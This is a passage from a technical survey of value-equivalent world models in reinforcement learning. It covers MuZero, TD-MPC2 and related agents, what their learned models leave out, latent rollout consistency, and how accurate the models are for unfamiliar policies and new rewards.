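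MuZero's search counts visits to separate moves, but a robot's motors can take any value within a range. EfficientZero handled simulated robots by dividing each motor's range into five settings. The number of combinations grows from 125 with three motors to about 95 trillion with 20, so the EfficientZero paper tests the method only on tasks with few motors.

TD-MPC avoids this problem by using model-predictive control, which compares whole sequences of continuous actions in the latent space. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists three losses for TD-MPC's model, for rewards, values and latent-state consistency. The last is a self-prediction loss like EfficientZero's.

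Unlike MuZero, TD-MPC trains its policy separately from the model. The policy learns to choose actions with high estimated values, and this training does not change the latent state. The model therefore has no policy target.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) kept this design in *TD-MPC2*, again without a decoder, and made it work on 104 control tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. They also trained one agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks with different bodies and action spaces. That agent's latent state has to support reward and value predictions for all 80 tasks, so it can discard less than a single-task agent's can.

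### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent agents mostly keep a training target in addition to value. For example, the agents that Voelcker and colleagues tested in 2025 combine a value-aware loss with self-prediction. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 system uses reward prediction to help decide which parts of an image to keep, but it still trains on observations.

Theoretical work still studies MuZero's original training method. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) analyzes it in systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, which are simple enough for proofs. The learner receives a stack of recent observations and predicts costs, values and actions from its latent state. As in MuZero, it has no separate loss for the latent dynamics and learns them only by predicting these quantities for future time steps.

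## What a value-equivalent model can leave out, and what trained ones do leave out

A model can misrepresent its environment in three ways and still give correct values. It can freeze or drop a variable that no value depends on. It can fail to distinguish states that have the same value. It can also replace real transitions with false ones whose errors cancel out. A trained model may omit other information because training is imperfect, and it takes experiments to find out what is missing.

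### Variables that no value depends on

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left lever that gives a reward of 1 and a right lever that gives no reward. A lamp on the wall alternates between red and green but has no effect on the levers. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pulling the left lever has a value of 10. A model that predicts a red lamp at every future step gives the same value, although it is wrong about the lamp half the time.

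Grimm and colleagues prove a general version in *Proper Value Equivalence*. They split the state into two parts, $x$ and $y$, and assume that the value functions of all policies in $\Pi$ depend only on $x$. For each possible $y_0$, they build a model that has the true rewards but always predicts $y_0$:

$$\tilde p(x', y' \mid x, y, a) = \begin{cases} p(x' \mid x, y, a) & \text{if } y' = y_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

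All these models are proper value equivalent for $\Pi$, because the Bellman update of a function that ignores $y$ needs only the probabilities of $x'$. There is one such model for every possible $y$. If $y$ is a video playing behind a robot, the model can predict the same frame forever, and any frame will do. One-step equivalence for all functions is stricter. It rules out the false model in the lamp example, because a function that is 1 when the lamp is red and 0 when it is green has a different Bellman update under that model than under the true environment.

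The assumption about values excludes policies that react to $y$. One such policy pulls the left lever when the lamp is red and the right lever when it is green. Starting from red, this policy is worth about 5.3 in the environment and 10 in the model. The model is therefore not proper value equivalent for the set of all deterministic policies. The agent can still plan perfectly with the model because reacting to the lamp never helps. This example shows that equivalence for all deterministic policies, though sufficient for optimal planning, is not necessary.

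### States that are worth the same

Rooms K and G in the earlier example have the same value under every policy, so a model can swap them without changing any policy's value. Other states share only their optimal value. For example, suppose two rooms each have a left and a right lever, and pulling either lever ends the episode. In one room only the left lever gives a reward of 1, and in the other only the right lever does. Both rooms have an optimal value of 1. A model that swaps the routes to these rooms gives the correct optimal value at the start, but the wrong value for the policy "always left".

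Whether this does any harm depends on how the agent uses the model. An agent that replans after every step sees which room it has entered and pulls the lever that gives the reward, while an agent that carries out a whole planned sequence without looking again pulls the wrong one.

### False transitions with correct values

Errors can also cancel between states of different value. In a corridor, an agent always moves forward and earns 1 for leaving at the end. Counting back from the exit, the squares are worth 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. From the fourth square, the agent really moves to the third, which is worth 0.81. A false model could instead let it jump to the second square with probability 9/19 and stay where it is with probability 10/19. The average value of the next square is

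$$\tfrac{9}{19} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{10}{19} \times 0.729 = 0.81$$

so the fourth square keeps its true value, although neither predicted move ever happens.

This balance holds only for the policies that $\Pi$ contains. It fails, for example, for a policy that moves forward everywhere except in the third square, where it stops for good. Under this policy, the fourth square is worth 0 in the environment but still 0.729 in the false model, because there the agent can jump over the third square.

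The diagonal moves in Four Rooms are errors of this type. Grimm and colleagues saw them when they followed the environment's optimal policy in one of their trained models, chosen at random, for 5,000 runs of 30 steps from the same corner. The model had learned from the value functions of 100,000 random policies, so the errors had to balance for far more than one policy. But training only approaches exact equality. Many of the random policies probably rarely reached the one rewarded corner, so distant squares would have values close to zero whatever the model predicts about them.

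### What state abstractions preserve

State abstraction, the older approach of merging states into groups, can follow stricter or looser rules. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, compare five of them. The strictest is bisimulation, which *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) states as two conditions. States $s_1$ and $s_2$ may share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

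$$r(s_1,a) = r(s_2,a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s' \in G} p(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in G} p(s' \mid s_2, a)$$

This rule can merge two states only if, for every action, the reward and the probability of moving into each group are the same from both. The other four rules compare values or best actions instead. Each row of the table gives a pair of rooms that its rule can merge but the rule above it cannot. Every action ends the episode except where noted in the table.

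| What merged states must share | Example of two rooms it can merge | Is planning still optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups (bisimulation) | Both pay 1 for any action | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | One pays 0.9 at once; the other pays nothing and leads to a room that pays 1 for any action | Yes |
| Optimal action values | One pays 0.9 at once; the other pays nothing and leads to a room that pays 1 for left and 0 for right | Yes |
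| The best action and its value | Left pays 1 in both; right pays 0.5 in one and 0 in the other | Yes |
| The best action only | Left is best in both, but pays 1 in one and 5 in the other | Not always |

The last rule can fail because the agent may have to choose which room to enter. If the two rooms form a single group, the agent has no reason to prefer the one that gives a reward of 5.

Learning needs more than planning does. Q-learning, which updates action values from experience, converges to an optimal policy under the first three rules. Under the fourth, it may never converge if the agent's behaviour keeps changing, although Walsh and colleagues report that its value estimates still lead to the best actions.

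They illustrate the rules with a grid in which the state also includes a colour and a counter. The agent can raise either, but this only lowers its reward. The penalty for raising the colour depends on the current colour, while the penalty for raising the counter is always 1. Optimal action values depend on both position and colour because they include the penalty for raising the colour, even though the agent should never do so. The best action and its value depend only on position. With 100 colours and 100 counter settings, each grid square corresponds to 10,000 states in the full problem, 100 under the rule for optimal action values, and one under the rule for the best action and its value. The rule for the best action alone keeps only the horizontal coordinate, and planning with just that coordinate gives a worse policy.

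Such savings can make an otherwise infeasible problem feasible. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) reports that its abstraction for robot control preserves the optimal action values, and that the system ran out of memory without any abstraction, so the two could not be compared.

Proper value equivalence for all policies resembles the second row of the table, since both preserve the value of every policy. MuZero's targets are closer to the fourth row, because they consist of rewards, the value of the agent's current behaviour and the moves its search ranks highest. But an abstraction only merges states, as when bisimulation drops the lamp and merges rooms K and G. It keeps the real transitions between groups, so none of the five rules can produce the false corridor, in which the agent jumps over a square. Grimm and colleagues make a related distinction,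 describing bisimulation as a guide to representing states and proper value equivalence as a guide to learning a model once the states are given.

### How much to drop for a given loss

These rules are all or nothing, but a small agent may have to accept some loss in value. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, treat the choice as a problem of lossy compression, like storing a photograph in a smaller file. They use the rate-distortion function from information theory:

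$$R(D) = \inf_{Z:\ \mathbb{E}[d(X,Z)] \le D} I(X;Z)$$

Here $X$ is the thing to compress, $Z$ is the compressed version, and the distortion $d(X,Z)$ measures the error from using $Z$ in place of $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits of information $Z$ contains about $X$. The function gives the smallest number of bits possible when the expected distortion must be at or below $D$.

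For example, suppose the agent doesn't know which of two levers pays 1 or whether the lamp is red or green, and the two possibilities are equally likely in each case. A full description takes two bits. The distortion is the reward the agent loses by relying on a compressed description. One bit is enough for zero loss, because the lamp doesn't affect the reward. Half a bit is enough if the agent accepts an average loss of 0.11, which means the model is right about the lever 89% of the time. If the agent accepts an average loss of 0.5, it needs no information, because it can guess.

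In Arumugam and Van Roy's method, $X$ is the true environment, and the agent's current beliefs assign a probability to each environment it might be in. The distortion measures how far a simplified environment is from being value equivalent to the true one. Before each episode, the agent computes the best compression of its current beliefs and tries to learn this simplified target. In posterior sampling, the standard method, the agent draws a complete environment from its beliefs and acts as if it were the true one, so it keeps trying to learn every detail.

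They illustrate the difference with an agent that faces many decision problems at once. Each action affects all of them, and the $n$th problem can yield a reward of at most $1/n$ per step. Posterior sampling keeps exploring all the problems, while an agent with limited capacity could concentrate on the first few. The example shows why ranking the problems by reward is useful, but $1/n$ shrinks slowly, so with 1,000 problems, those after the hundredth could still supply 31% of the maximum reward. If the limits shrank as $1/n^2$, those same problems could supply only about 0.5%.

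Arumugam and Van Roy bound the total reward that their agent loses while it learns. A designer can set the acceptable loss and get a bound for the simplest model that meets it, or set the agent's capacity and get a bound for the best model that fits. The agent must hold and compress a probability distribution over whole environments. MuZero and its successors do not do this, so the theory describes what an ideal learner would drop but provides little evidence of what a trained network has dropped.

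### Which errors harm a plan

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) make the practical case for omission with an experiment that keeps the size of a model's errors fixed and changes where they fall. An agent in an 8-by-8 grid has 60 steps to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The state has 12 variables. Six matter to the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent holds the key, and whether the door is open. The six irrelevant variables include a bit that flips at every step, like the lamp, and the positions of two distracting objects.

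The team built 48 models by adding random noise to the true transitions, with one noise level for the variables that matter and another for the rest. A planner searched four steps ahead in each model.

| Model | Average error, all variables | Weighted error, relevant variables | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0.000 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant variables only | 0.151 | 0.000 | 97% |
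| Noise mainly on relevant variables | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The two noisy models differ by about 1% in total error but by 60 percentage points in success rate. Across all 48 models and seven learned ones, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on relevant variables. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher error always goes with lower success.

Part of this result is guaranteed by the design, because the planner scores predicted states with a table of exact optimal values that depends only on the six relevant variables. Errors in the other six therefore cannot affect its decisions, though they might affect a planner that uses a learned value function. The experiment still shows how badly a standard accuracy score can mislead a designer choosing between models. Wang and colleagues also made one of the irrelevant variables determine which of two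 goals was safe, and a model with noise on that variable fell from 97% to 82%. The variables a model can leave out therefore depend on the task.

However, neither error measure reliably ranked the seven learned models. The standard network, trained equally on all 12 variables, reached the goal in 75% of episodes. A network trained only on the six relevant variables had the lowest relevant error of the seven but reached the goal in 4% of episodes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its rollouts drifting away from the situations it had trained on. The network probably still received the other six variables as inputs and, after the first step, filled them with its own untrained predictions. A latent model that also removes a variable from its inputs would not have this particular problem.

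Rare events caused another failure. One network was trained on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. After a pickup, the network predicted only 0.19 for "holding the key", and the door needs at least 0.5 to open. Its average errors looked small, but the planner never succeeded because no path in the model led through the door. Giving extra weight to pickups and door openings in training produced the best learned model, with 79% success, but giving extra weight to all the relevant variables reduced success to 35%.

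### What MuZero's latent states hold

In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) orders agents by what their latent states are meant to keep, from faithful copies of the observation to task-relevant summaries. Kim classifies MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 as value-equivalent models. That label is too simple for EfficientZero and TD-MPC2, which also have a self-prediction loss. MuZero is the clearest example, and researchers examined its internals early on.

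de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The true state consists of the car's position and velocity, and the latent state had four numbers. They encoded the whole range of positions and velocities and drew the resulting latent states in three dimensions. The picture was recognisably the original grid, bent and stretched. MuZero had recovered much of the state without any loss that asked for it.

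States with high and low values lay far apart in the latent space, although they are often neighbours in the original grid. De Vries and colleagues conclude that the space groups states that are a few moves apart. They also point out that such states have similar values in MountainCar, because there is one starting region and one goal. The picture is therefore equally consistent with a space arranged by value.

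They then traced the same successful run in two ways. For one path, they encoded every real observation. For the other, they encoded only the first and computed the later states with the dynamics function. The paths separated, and the second moved into a region that encoded observations did not occupy. This happened repeatedly across experiments, and MuZero's loss does not penalize it.

The agents could still make good decisions from the displaced latent states. In one test, they received a real observation only once every few steps and relied on the model in between. All of them solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps, although the model was unrolled for only three steps during training. With longer gaps, most got worse. These results come from a single run per setting on a very simple task.

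Later work added losses to make the latent states easier to read. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) studies versions of MuZero with a reconstruction loss and a self-prediction loss, and cites earlier evidence that reconstruction lets MuZero predict observations without changing its planning much. But training with a reconstruction loss may add information to the latent states, so what researchers find in them may not be present in the original MuZero.

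### Latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turned the comparison of two paths into a measurement and applied it to three current agents. They call a latent model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, applying the model to a latent state must give the same result as acting in the environment and encoding the outcome. Second, different environment states must have different latent states. The second condition rules out merging any states, so a model that drops the lamp is unfaithful by definition, however well it plans.

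Their measure, latent rollout consistency, tests the first condition:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2\big(z_H,\ \hat z_H\big)$$

Here $z_H$ is the latent state the encoder computes from the real observations up to step $H$, and $\hat z_H$ is the one the model reaches by itself after $H$ steps with the same actions. $R^2$ measures how much of the variation between episodes the prediction captures. It is 100% for a perfect prediction and 0% for one no better than always predicting the average.

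A model can score well without being faithful, because a latent state that never changes is easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also trained small networks to read the true positions and velocities from the latent states. To check the measure itself, they decoded the predicted latent states and compared the results with the simulator. Scores from this comparison agreed closely with the original scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81, although models trained on images scored somewhat better against the simulator.

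They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. LeWM learns only to predict its next latent state, without rewards or reconstruction, and a planner uses the finished model afterwards. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, to swing up a pole on a cart (CartPole), and to move a two-joint arm to a target (Reacher). Each agent learned either from the simulator's exact state or from camera images. The test data were 1,000 episodes of varied random actions per task. The CartPole results were:

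| Agent | Trained to predict | Exact state, 10 steps | Exact state, 30 steps | Images, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Observations and rewards | 95.2% | 81.9% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | Rewards, values and the next latent state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWM | The next latent state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 solved the swing-up task from images, even though their models' predictions were badly wrong within ten steps. LeWM had the most consistent rollouts but scored only 151 points out of about 1,000 from images. A swing-up takes longer than 30 steps, and LeWM's planner has no learned values to estimate the return beyond that point.

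Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the agents solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully, but LeWM appears to be an exception in their own CartPole results. When it received the exact state as input, its consistency was still 99.9% after 30 steps, and it scored 757. The conclusion is much better supported for agents that learn from images.

The random test actions could have put the agents at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the measurements on episodes in which each agent chose its own actions. Consistency was higher only for LeWM with images on Reacher.

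### Planning without the learned values

To find out what was making up for the poor predictions, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict rewards, values and actions. They kept the latent dynamics fixed and added a small network that decodes the physical state from a latent state. A new planner then searched for the action sequence that brought this decoded state closest to the goal.

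With the exact state as input, the stripped-down agent matched the complete one's score of about 900 on the two swing-up tasks, provided it planned 20 to 50 steps ahead. With images, it levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, planning one step ahead was enough for a score of about 950, and both versions solved the task.

The complete TD-MPC2 agent relies on its learned action values after the third step, so by design it doesn't need the accurate step-30 predictions that this test requires. The drop in score may also come partly from the added network, which can make errors on latent states that have drifted from real encodings. Still, the result indicates that the knowledge needed for a swing-up from images is mostly in the learned values and policy, and much less in the latent dynamics.

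The same separation between reward and consistency appeared in a much larger model, a 317-million-parameter TD-MPC2 agent trained on 30 control tasks at once. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and 30-step consistency was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero ($p = 0.56$). On most of the tasks with a walking figure, the agent earned close to the maximum reward with a consistency near zero. The agent received exact states, so camera images did not cause the low consistency. Consistency was lower on tasks with more state variables.

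### Omission or error

These results don't show that training on values causes the gap between reward and consistency. TD-MPC2 had low latent rollout consistency even though its self-prediction loss trains almost exactly what that metric measures, albeit over short rollouts. DreamerV3 has a similar gap even though it reconstructs its observations.

The agents were also missing information that a value-equivalent model needs. When they worked from images, their latent states held positions accurately but velocities much less accurately. In a swing-up, the speed of the pole strongly affects what the agent can achieve, so a model that gets the speed wrong will get values wrong too. A single image doesn't show speed, so the agents have to infer it from several. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocities at the start of each rollout, TD-MPC2's ten-step consistency on CartPole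 rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, but its reward hardly changed. DreamerV3 did not benefit from the same information.

They also tested whether the agents fail even when nothing is missing from the input. They passed CartPole's exact state through a fixed network that scrambles the numbers without losing information, and trained LeWM on the result. LeWM still solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three. Its rollouts became less consistent as the number of layers grew.

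## How accurate the learned model is for unfamiliar policies

Even if the reward never changes, a learning agent keeps changing its policy and uses planning to find a better one. A model trained on the agent's past behaviour may be accurate for that behaviour but wrong for the alternatives the planner must compare with it.

In cartpole, an agent can be given a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. A skilled agent almost never drops the pole, so nearly all the rewards in its recent data are 1. A model that predicts a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does, fits these data and gives the skilled policy its correct value. But it also predicts a total reward of 10 over the next ten steps for a policy that drops the pole after six, when the real total is 6 (ignoring the discount). A planner that uses only this model's rewards scores every push the same.

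*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from recorded data, describes the general problem that training fits the model on states the old policy visited, while planning applies it to states the new policy would visit. The second term of the simulation lemma in the first section accounts for this shift in states.

If the model overrates an unfamiliar action, the agent will probably try it, and the new data will correct the model. But the agent may never try the best action if the model underrates it, like the agent that never enters the vault in the earlier example.

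### The agents and the measure of error

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close MuZero's models come to value equivalence. They trained agents in cartpole, the Atari game Breakout, and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. For Breakout they used EfficientZero's code without its improvements, so all the models learned from MuZero's original targets. They saved each agent's networks at several points in training.

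| | Cartpole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, each with its own random seed | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Length of model rollouts in training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Length of action sequences in the probability test | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Planning horizon in the search test | 16 | 128 | 32 |

(The paper's text gives 20 agents for Breakout, but its appendix lists only ten seeds.)

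To measure the value prediction error, the team started from a real state and applied the same $h$ actions in the environment and in the model. The error is the difference between the two discounted sums of rewards:

$$\left|\ \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat r^k\ \right|$$

For a whole policy, they averaged the signed difference over the action sequences that the policy would produce in the real environment and then took the absolute value, so errors can cancel. If the model is 0.2 too high on one sequence and 0.2 too low on another, and the policy produces each one half the time, the error for the policy is zero.

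This measure covers only predicted rewards. MuZero's search also adds a learned value at the end of each path, so the measure doesn't show how accurate the search's complete estimates are.

### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar behaviour

He and colleagues first tested each model on the policy that had collected its data. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with the horizon in all three environments, even though no test was longer than the rollouts used in training. They conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for this policy. Since training rarely makes a model exactly value equivalent, comparing these errors with those for other policies is more informative.

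For that comparison, they took every possible action sequence of a fixed length (256 per state in cartpole), ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them, and averaged the errors at each rank. Less likely sequences had larger errors. This held in every environment and became clearer as training went on, possibly because the agents' behaviour became more predictable and produced less data about other behaviour.

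Lack of data may not be the only cause. The sequences that a good agent avoids often end in a fall or a crash, where the reward changes suddenly and would be harder for any model to predict. The ranking can't separate these two explanations.

No sensible agent would follow many of the unlikely sequences. The team therefore used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Every model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In cartpole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies. This is the most direct evidence of a limit on planning, because planning early in training is supposed to find those later, better policies sooner.

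The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn much the same reward over five steps. Over 50 steps, the mismatch between models and policies was more pronounced, but the errors were much larger everywhere. Compounding errors account for part of the increase, because a 50-step rollout is five to ten times as long as those the models were trained on.

### Search with and without the policy prior

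He and colleagues call the predicted action probabilities that guide MuZero's search the policy prior. They compared this guided search with a free search that gives all actions equal prior probability, running both in the learned model and in the true environment. To isolate the model's contribution, they estimated the value of each new position with a random rollout instead of the value network.

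| Environment | Free search in the learned model | Guided search in the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Worked to some extent, but much worse than in the true environment | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Never better than the prior alone |

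In cartpole and Lunar Lander, guided search improved on the prior much more when it used the true environment than when it used the learned model. He et al. conclude that the model's errors limit how far planning can improve the policy.

However, the test is harsh because the random rollouts last up to 128 steps, while the models were trained on 5 or 10 steps of purposeful play. MuZero itself never uses its model this way. With the value network in place, the agents scored much better with search than with the prior alone throughout training, although the value network may explain part of the improvement.

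### How the prior limits the error

In MuZero's search formula, the bonus for a rarely tried action is proportional to its prior probability. If a search has tried one action 49 times and another never, an untried action with a prior probability of 1% gets a bonus of about 0.09, and the search doesn't try it. If there are four equally likely actions, the untried action's prior is 25% and its bonus is about 2.2. This is more than the maximum rescaled return of 1, so the search tries the action immediately.

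Training makes the prior imitate the search policy, which also collects the data. The model has therefore been trained on plenty of data for most actions with a high prior probability. Jinke He and colleagues checked this in cartpole after 2,000 training steps. Search guided by the prior stayed closer to the prior than unguided search did, and the model's value errors were smaller along the guided search's simulated paths.

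They infer that MuZero's prior both saves time and keeps the search where the model is more accurate. AlphaZero's prior only saves time, because AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game. This fits their finding that, outside Breakout, removing the prior hurt the search more in the learned model than in the true environment, and extra simulations did not quickly make up for it. However, the prior also discourages the search from trying unfamiliar actions that happen to be good.

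Staying close to familiar behaviour should matter most when an agent learns only from recorded data and can't correct an error by trying the action. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) studies this case using MuZero Unplugged, a version of MuZero for recorded data. The paper's method replaces MuZero Unplugged's tree search with a single step of look-ahead and keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data. It outperformed MuZero Unplugged by 43% on a large Atari benchmark. The method also addresses random environments, poorly chosen model designs and small computing budgets, so better handling of unfamiliar actions may explain only part of the gain.

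### How much planning adds to a trained agent

If planning can improve only slightly on the prior, a trained agent should lose little when it stops searching. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, found this in most of the eight tasks they studied. One of their versions of MuZero searched throughout training but took its actions straight from the prior in the final test. Its scores are below, on a scale where an untrained agent gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100:

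| Task | Score without search in the final test |
|---|---|
| Hero (Atari) | 100.3 |
| Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pacman) | 96.8 |
| Cheetah (running) | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 92.5 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 88.1 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 87.7 |
| Go on a 9-by-9 board | 55.5 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 32.6 |

The median was 90.3. Search made a bigger difference during training. An agent that looked only one step ahead in training and never searched in the test had a median of 46.7. Deeper search in training raised this to 68.5 when the agent used it only to compute learning targets, and to 66.7 when it used it only to collect data.

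Search may add little in the final test even when the model is good, because the prior may already have learned most of what a search could find. Hamrick and colleagues therefore let trained agents search in the true simulator on all the tasks except Go. The median gain over normal MuZero was only about 2 percentage points, so on many of these tasks a perfect model would hardly have helped. The main exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled with 625 simulations, but there the search also had access to hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. With 625 simulations in the learned model, the median fell 4.7 points below normal MuZero, possibly because of compounding errors.

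Hamrick and colleagues also tried a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and expands all actions in turn. Performance collapsed even in the true simulator, where the search did not use the learned model, so model error could not have caused the failure. The search still relied on the learned value function, and the team suspects that value estimates are least accurate after actions the agent rarely takes. In He and colleagues' test, which had no value network, free search in cartpole did much better in the true environment than in the model. The two experiments suggest that the model and the value function are both less accurate after rarely taken actions, and that the prior protects the search from both sources of error.

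### A model that helps without accurate planning

He et al. speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by shaping the network's internal representation. Training the model to predict several steps ahead may produce latent states that are better for estimating values and choosing actions than those learned by a method that looks one step ahead.

Neither paper tests this directly. Hamrick and colleagues' one-step agent comes closest, but it both searched less than the others and used a model trained on one-step instead of five-step predictions. A cleaner test would be to train the model on five-step predictions and never search with it. The explanation also can't hold for every task, because in Go and Acrobot the trained agents lost much of their performance without search.

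*Demystifying MuZero Planning* suggests another reason an inaccurate model can still be useful. A search averages many predicted values, and their errors may cancel. In Go, the average over 15 or 30 model steps was much more accurate than single values, because some were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a narrow range. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, a game in which players try to place five stones in a row. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

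The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the errors average to zero. A model that consistently overrates an unfamiliar action violates that assumption, and more simulations won't remove the error.

### Is the value-only loss to blame?

He et al. studied only MuZero's original loss. They expected losses with more detailed targets to generalize better when data are scarce, but left the comparison to future work.

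Models trained on full observations have the same problem to some degree. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) tests a next-state model that was trained on data from one policy and kept fixed while the policy improved. The model's error grew as the policy moved away from the original, though less so when the model had more training data. *WorldGym* (2025) uses a video-generating model to estimate how well robot policies would perform. The model overestimated the values of unfamiliar policies at every noise level tested but still ranked them correctly, which is enough for choosing among them.

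*Demystifying MuZero Planning* tested final networks on 500 recent games and on 500 games from the start of training, when the agent played badly. The errors were generally larger on the early games. All the networks had trained with a reconstruction loss, and the Atari networks also with a self-prediction loss, so these added losses did not eliminate the problem. The experiment doesn't show whether they reduced it.

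The value function in TD-MPC2, which has a self-prediction loss, has a similar problem. The planner collects the data, but the value function evaluates a separate policy that does not imitate the planner. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the estimated values exceeded the true ones by 15% on a simple hopping task, 231% on a dog-trotting task and 2,159% on a humanoid-running task. An agent that followed the value function alone would visit the overrated states and correct the estimates, but the planner often finds better actions and never visits those states. Lin and colleagues improved performance, especially on the humanoid tasks, by adding a term that keeps the policy close to the planner's recorded actions.

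*Dream-MPC* (2026) examines the same agent on a running-dog task, where the overestimation was smaller and turned into underestimation late in training. Another test evaluated a much stronger agent's policy with the value function of a TD-MPC2 agent that had trained without planning. The estimates were low and almost the same for every episode. This resembles He and colleagues' result with early models and later policies, although here the error is in the value function.

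Narrow data can therefore cause these failures under any of the losses, but a value-only loss rules out fewer of the models that fail. In the cartpole example, a model that always predicts a reward of 1 fits the skilled agent's rewards and values. To fit the recorded pole angles as well, the model would have to learn how each push tilts the pole, and it might then correctly predict a fall even if the data contains none. MuZero's policy targets have some of the same effect, because the best push depends on which way the pole is leaning.

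Hamrick and colleagues provide a little evidence that this loss of accuracy matters. They added a reconstruction loss to MuZero on five tasks. Final performance hardly changed, although the agent began improving sooner on every task except Humanoid. The clearest benefit was on Acrobot, for the version that used search to compute learning targets but acted from the prior. It earned some reward with the reconstruction loss but learned nothing without it. The search in this version evaluates actions that the agent may not go on to take, so a model that is wrong about unfamiliar behaviour should do particular harm. But this is a single task, and the team attributes the failure to compounding errors in the poorer model learned without reconstruction.

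*Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (Vakalis, 2026) compares TD-MPC2 with LeWM, which learns only by self-prediction, on the cheetah running task. After five steps, LeWM's error in predicting the observations and reward was 0.384, against 0.840 for TD-MPC2. The agents differ in more than their losses, and the test did not sort episodes by how unfamiliar the actions were, so it can't show which loss produces a more accurate model for a new policy. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's tests of latent rollout consistency, unfamiliar actions were not the main source of error, and letting the agents choose their own actions helped in only one case.

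Vakalis also found that raw reward errors can be a poor guide to a model's quality. Across five sizes of a multi-task TD-MPC2 agent, the reward error stayed between 0.028 and 0.091, while the error in the latent rollouts ranged from 0.28 to 2.62. The largest agent had the worst rollouts and earned a return of only 0.9 on the running task, but its reward error still looked small, even though it was the highest of the five. Dividing the reward and value errors by the normal spread of their targets was enough to rank the five agents correctly.

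## Why the missing structure can hurt on a new task

A value-equivalent model has to produce correct values for only one reward function. In the two-room example, left leads to room K and right leads to room G, both rooms give a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose that in a new task K still gives 1 but G gives 0. Going left is now worth 0.9 and going right is worth 0. The model that swaps the rooms reverses these values, so an agent that plans with it goes right and gets no reward. This happens even if the designer gives the agent the correct new reward function.

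A model that sends both actions to K values both at 0.9, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

More generally, suppose that in the model, left leads to K with probability $x$ and right leads to K with probability $y$. Under the old reward, every choice of $x$ and $y$ gave the true values. Under the new reward, left has a value of $0.9x$ in the model and right has a value of $0.9y$, so the agent reliably chooses correctly only if $x > y$. If training set $x$ and $y$ at random, $x$ would be greater than $y$ half the time.

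A proper value-equivalent model can omit the rooms, because it can give a reward of 0.9 at the start and end the episode there. When the new reward function replaces the old one, this model never reaches K and predicts 0 for both actions.

Value equivalence under one reward therefore implies nothing about a reward that separates states the model has merged or swapped.

### Rewards that the old model still covers

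The swapped model would still give every action its true value under some new rewards, such as a reward of 2 instead of 1 in both rooms.

Suppose the agent knows the new reward exactly, and let $v'$ be the value function of some policy under that reward. The model gives the policy its true values if, for every state and action,

$$\sum_{s'} \big(p(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, v'(s') = 0$$

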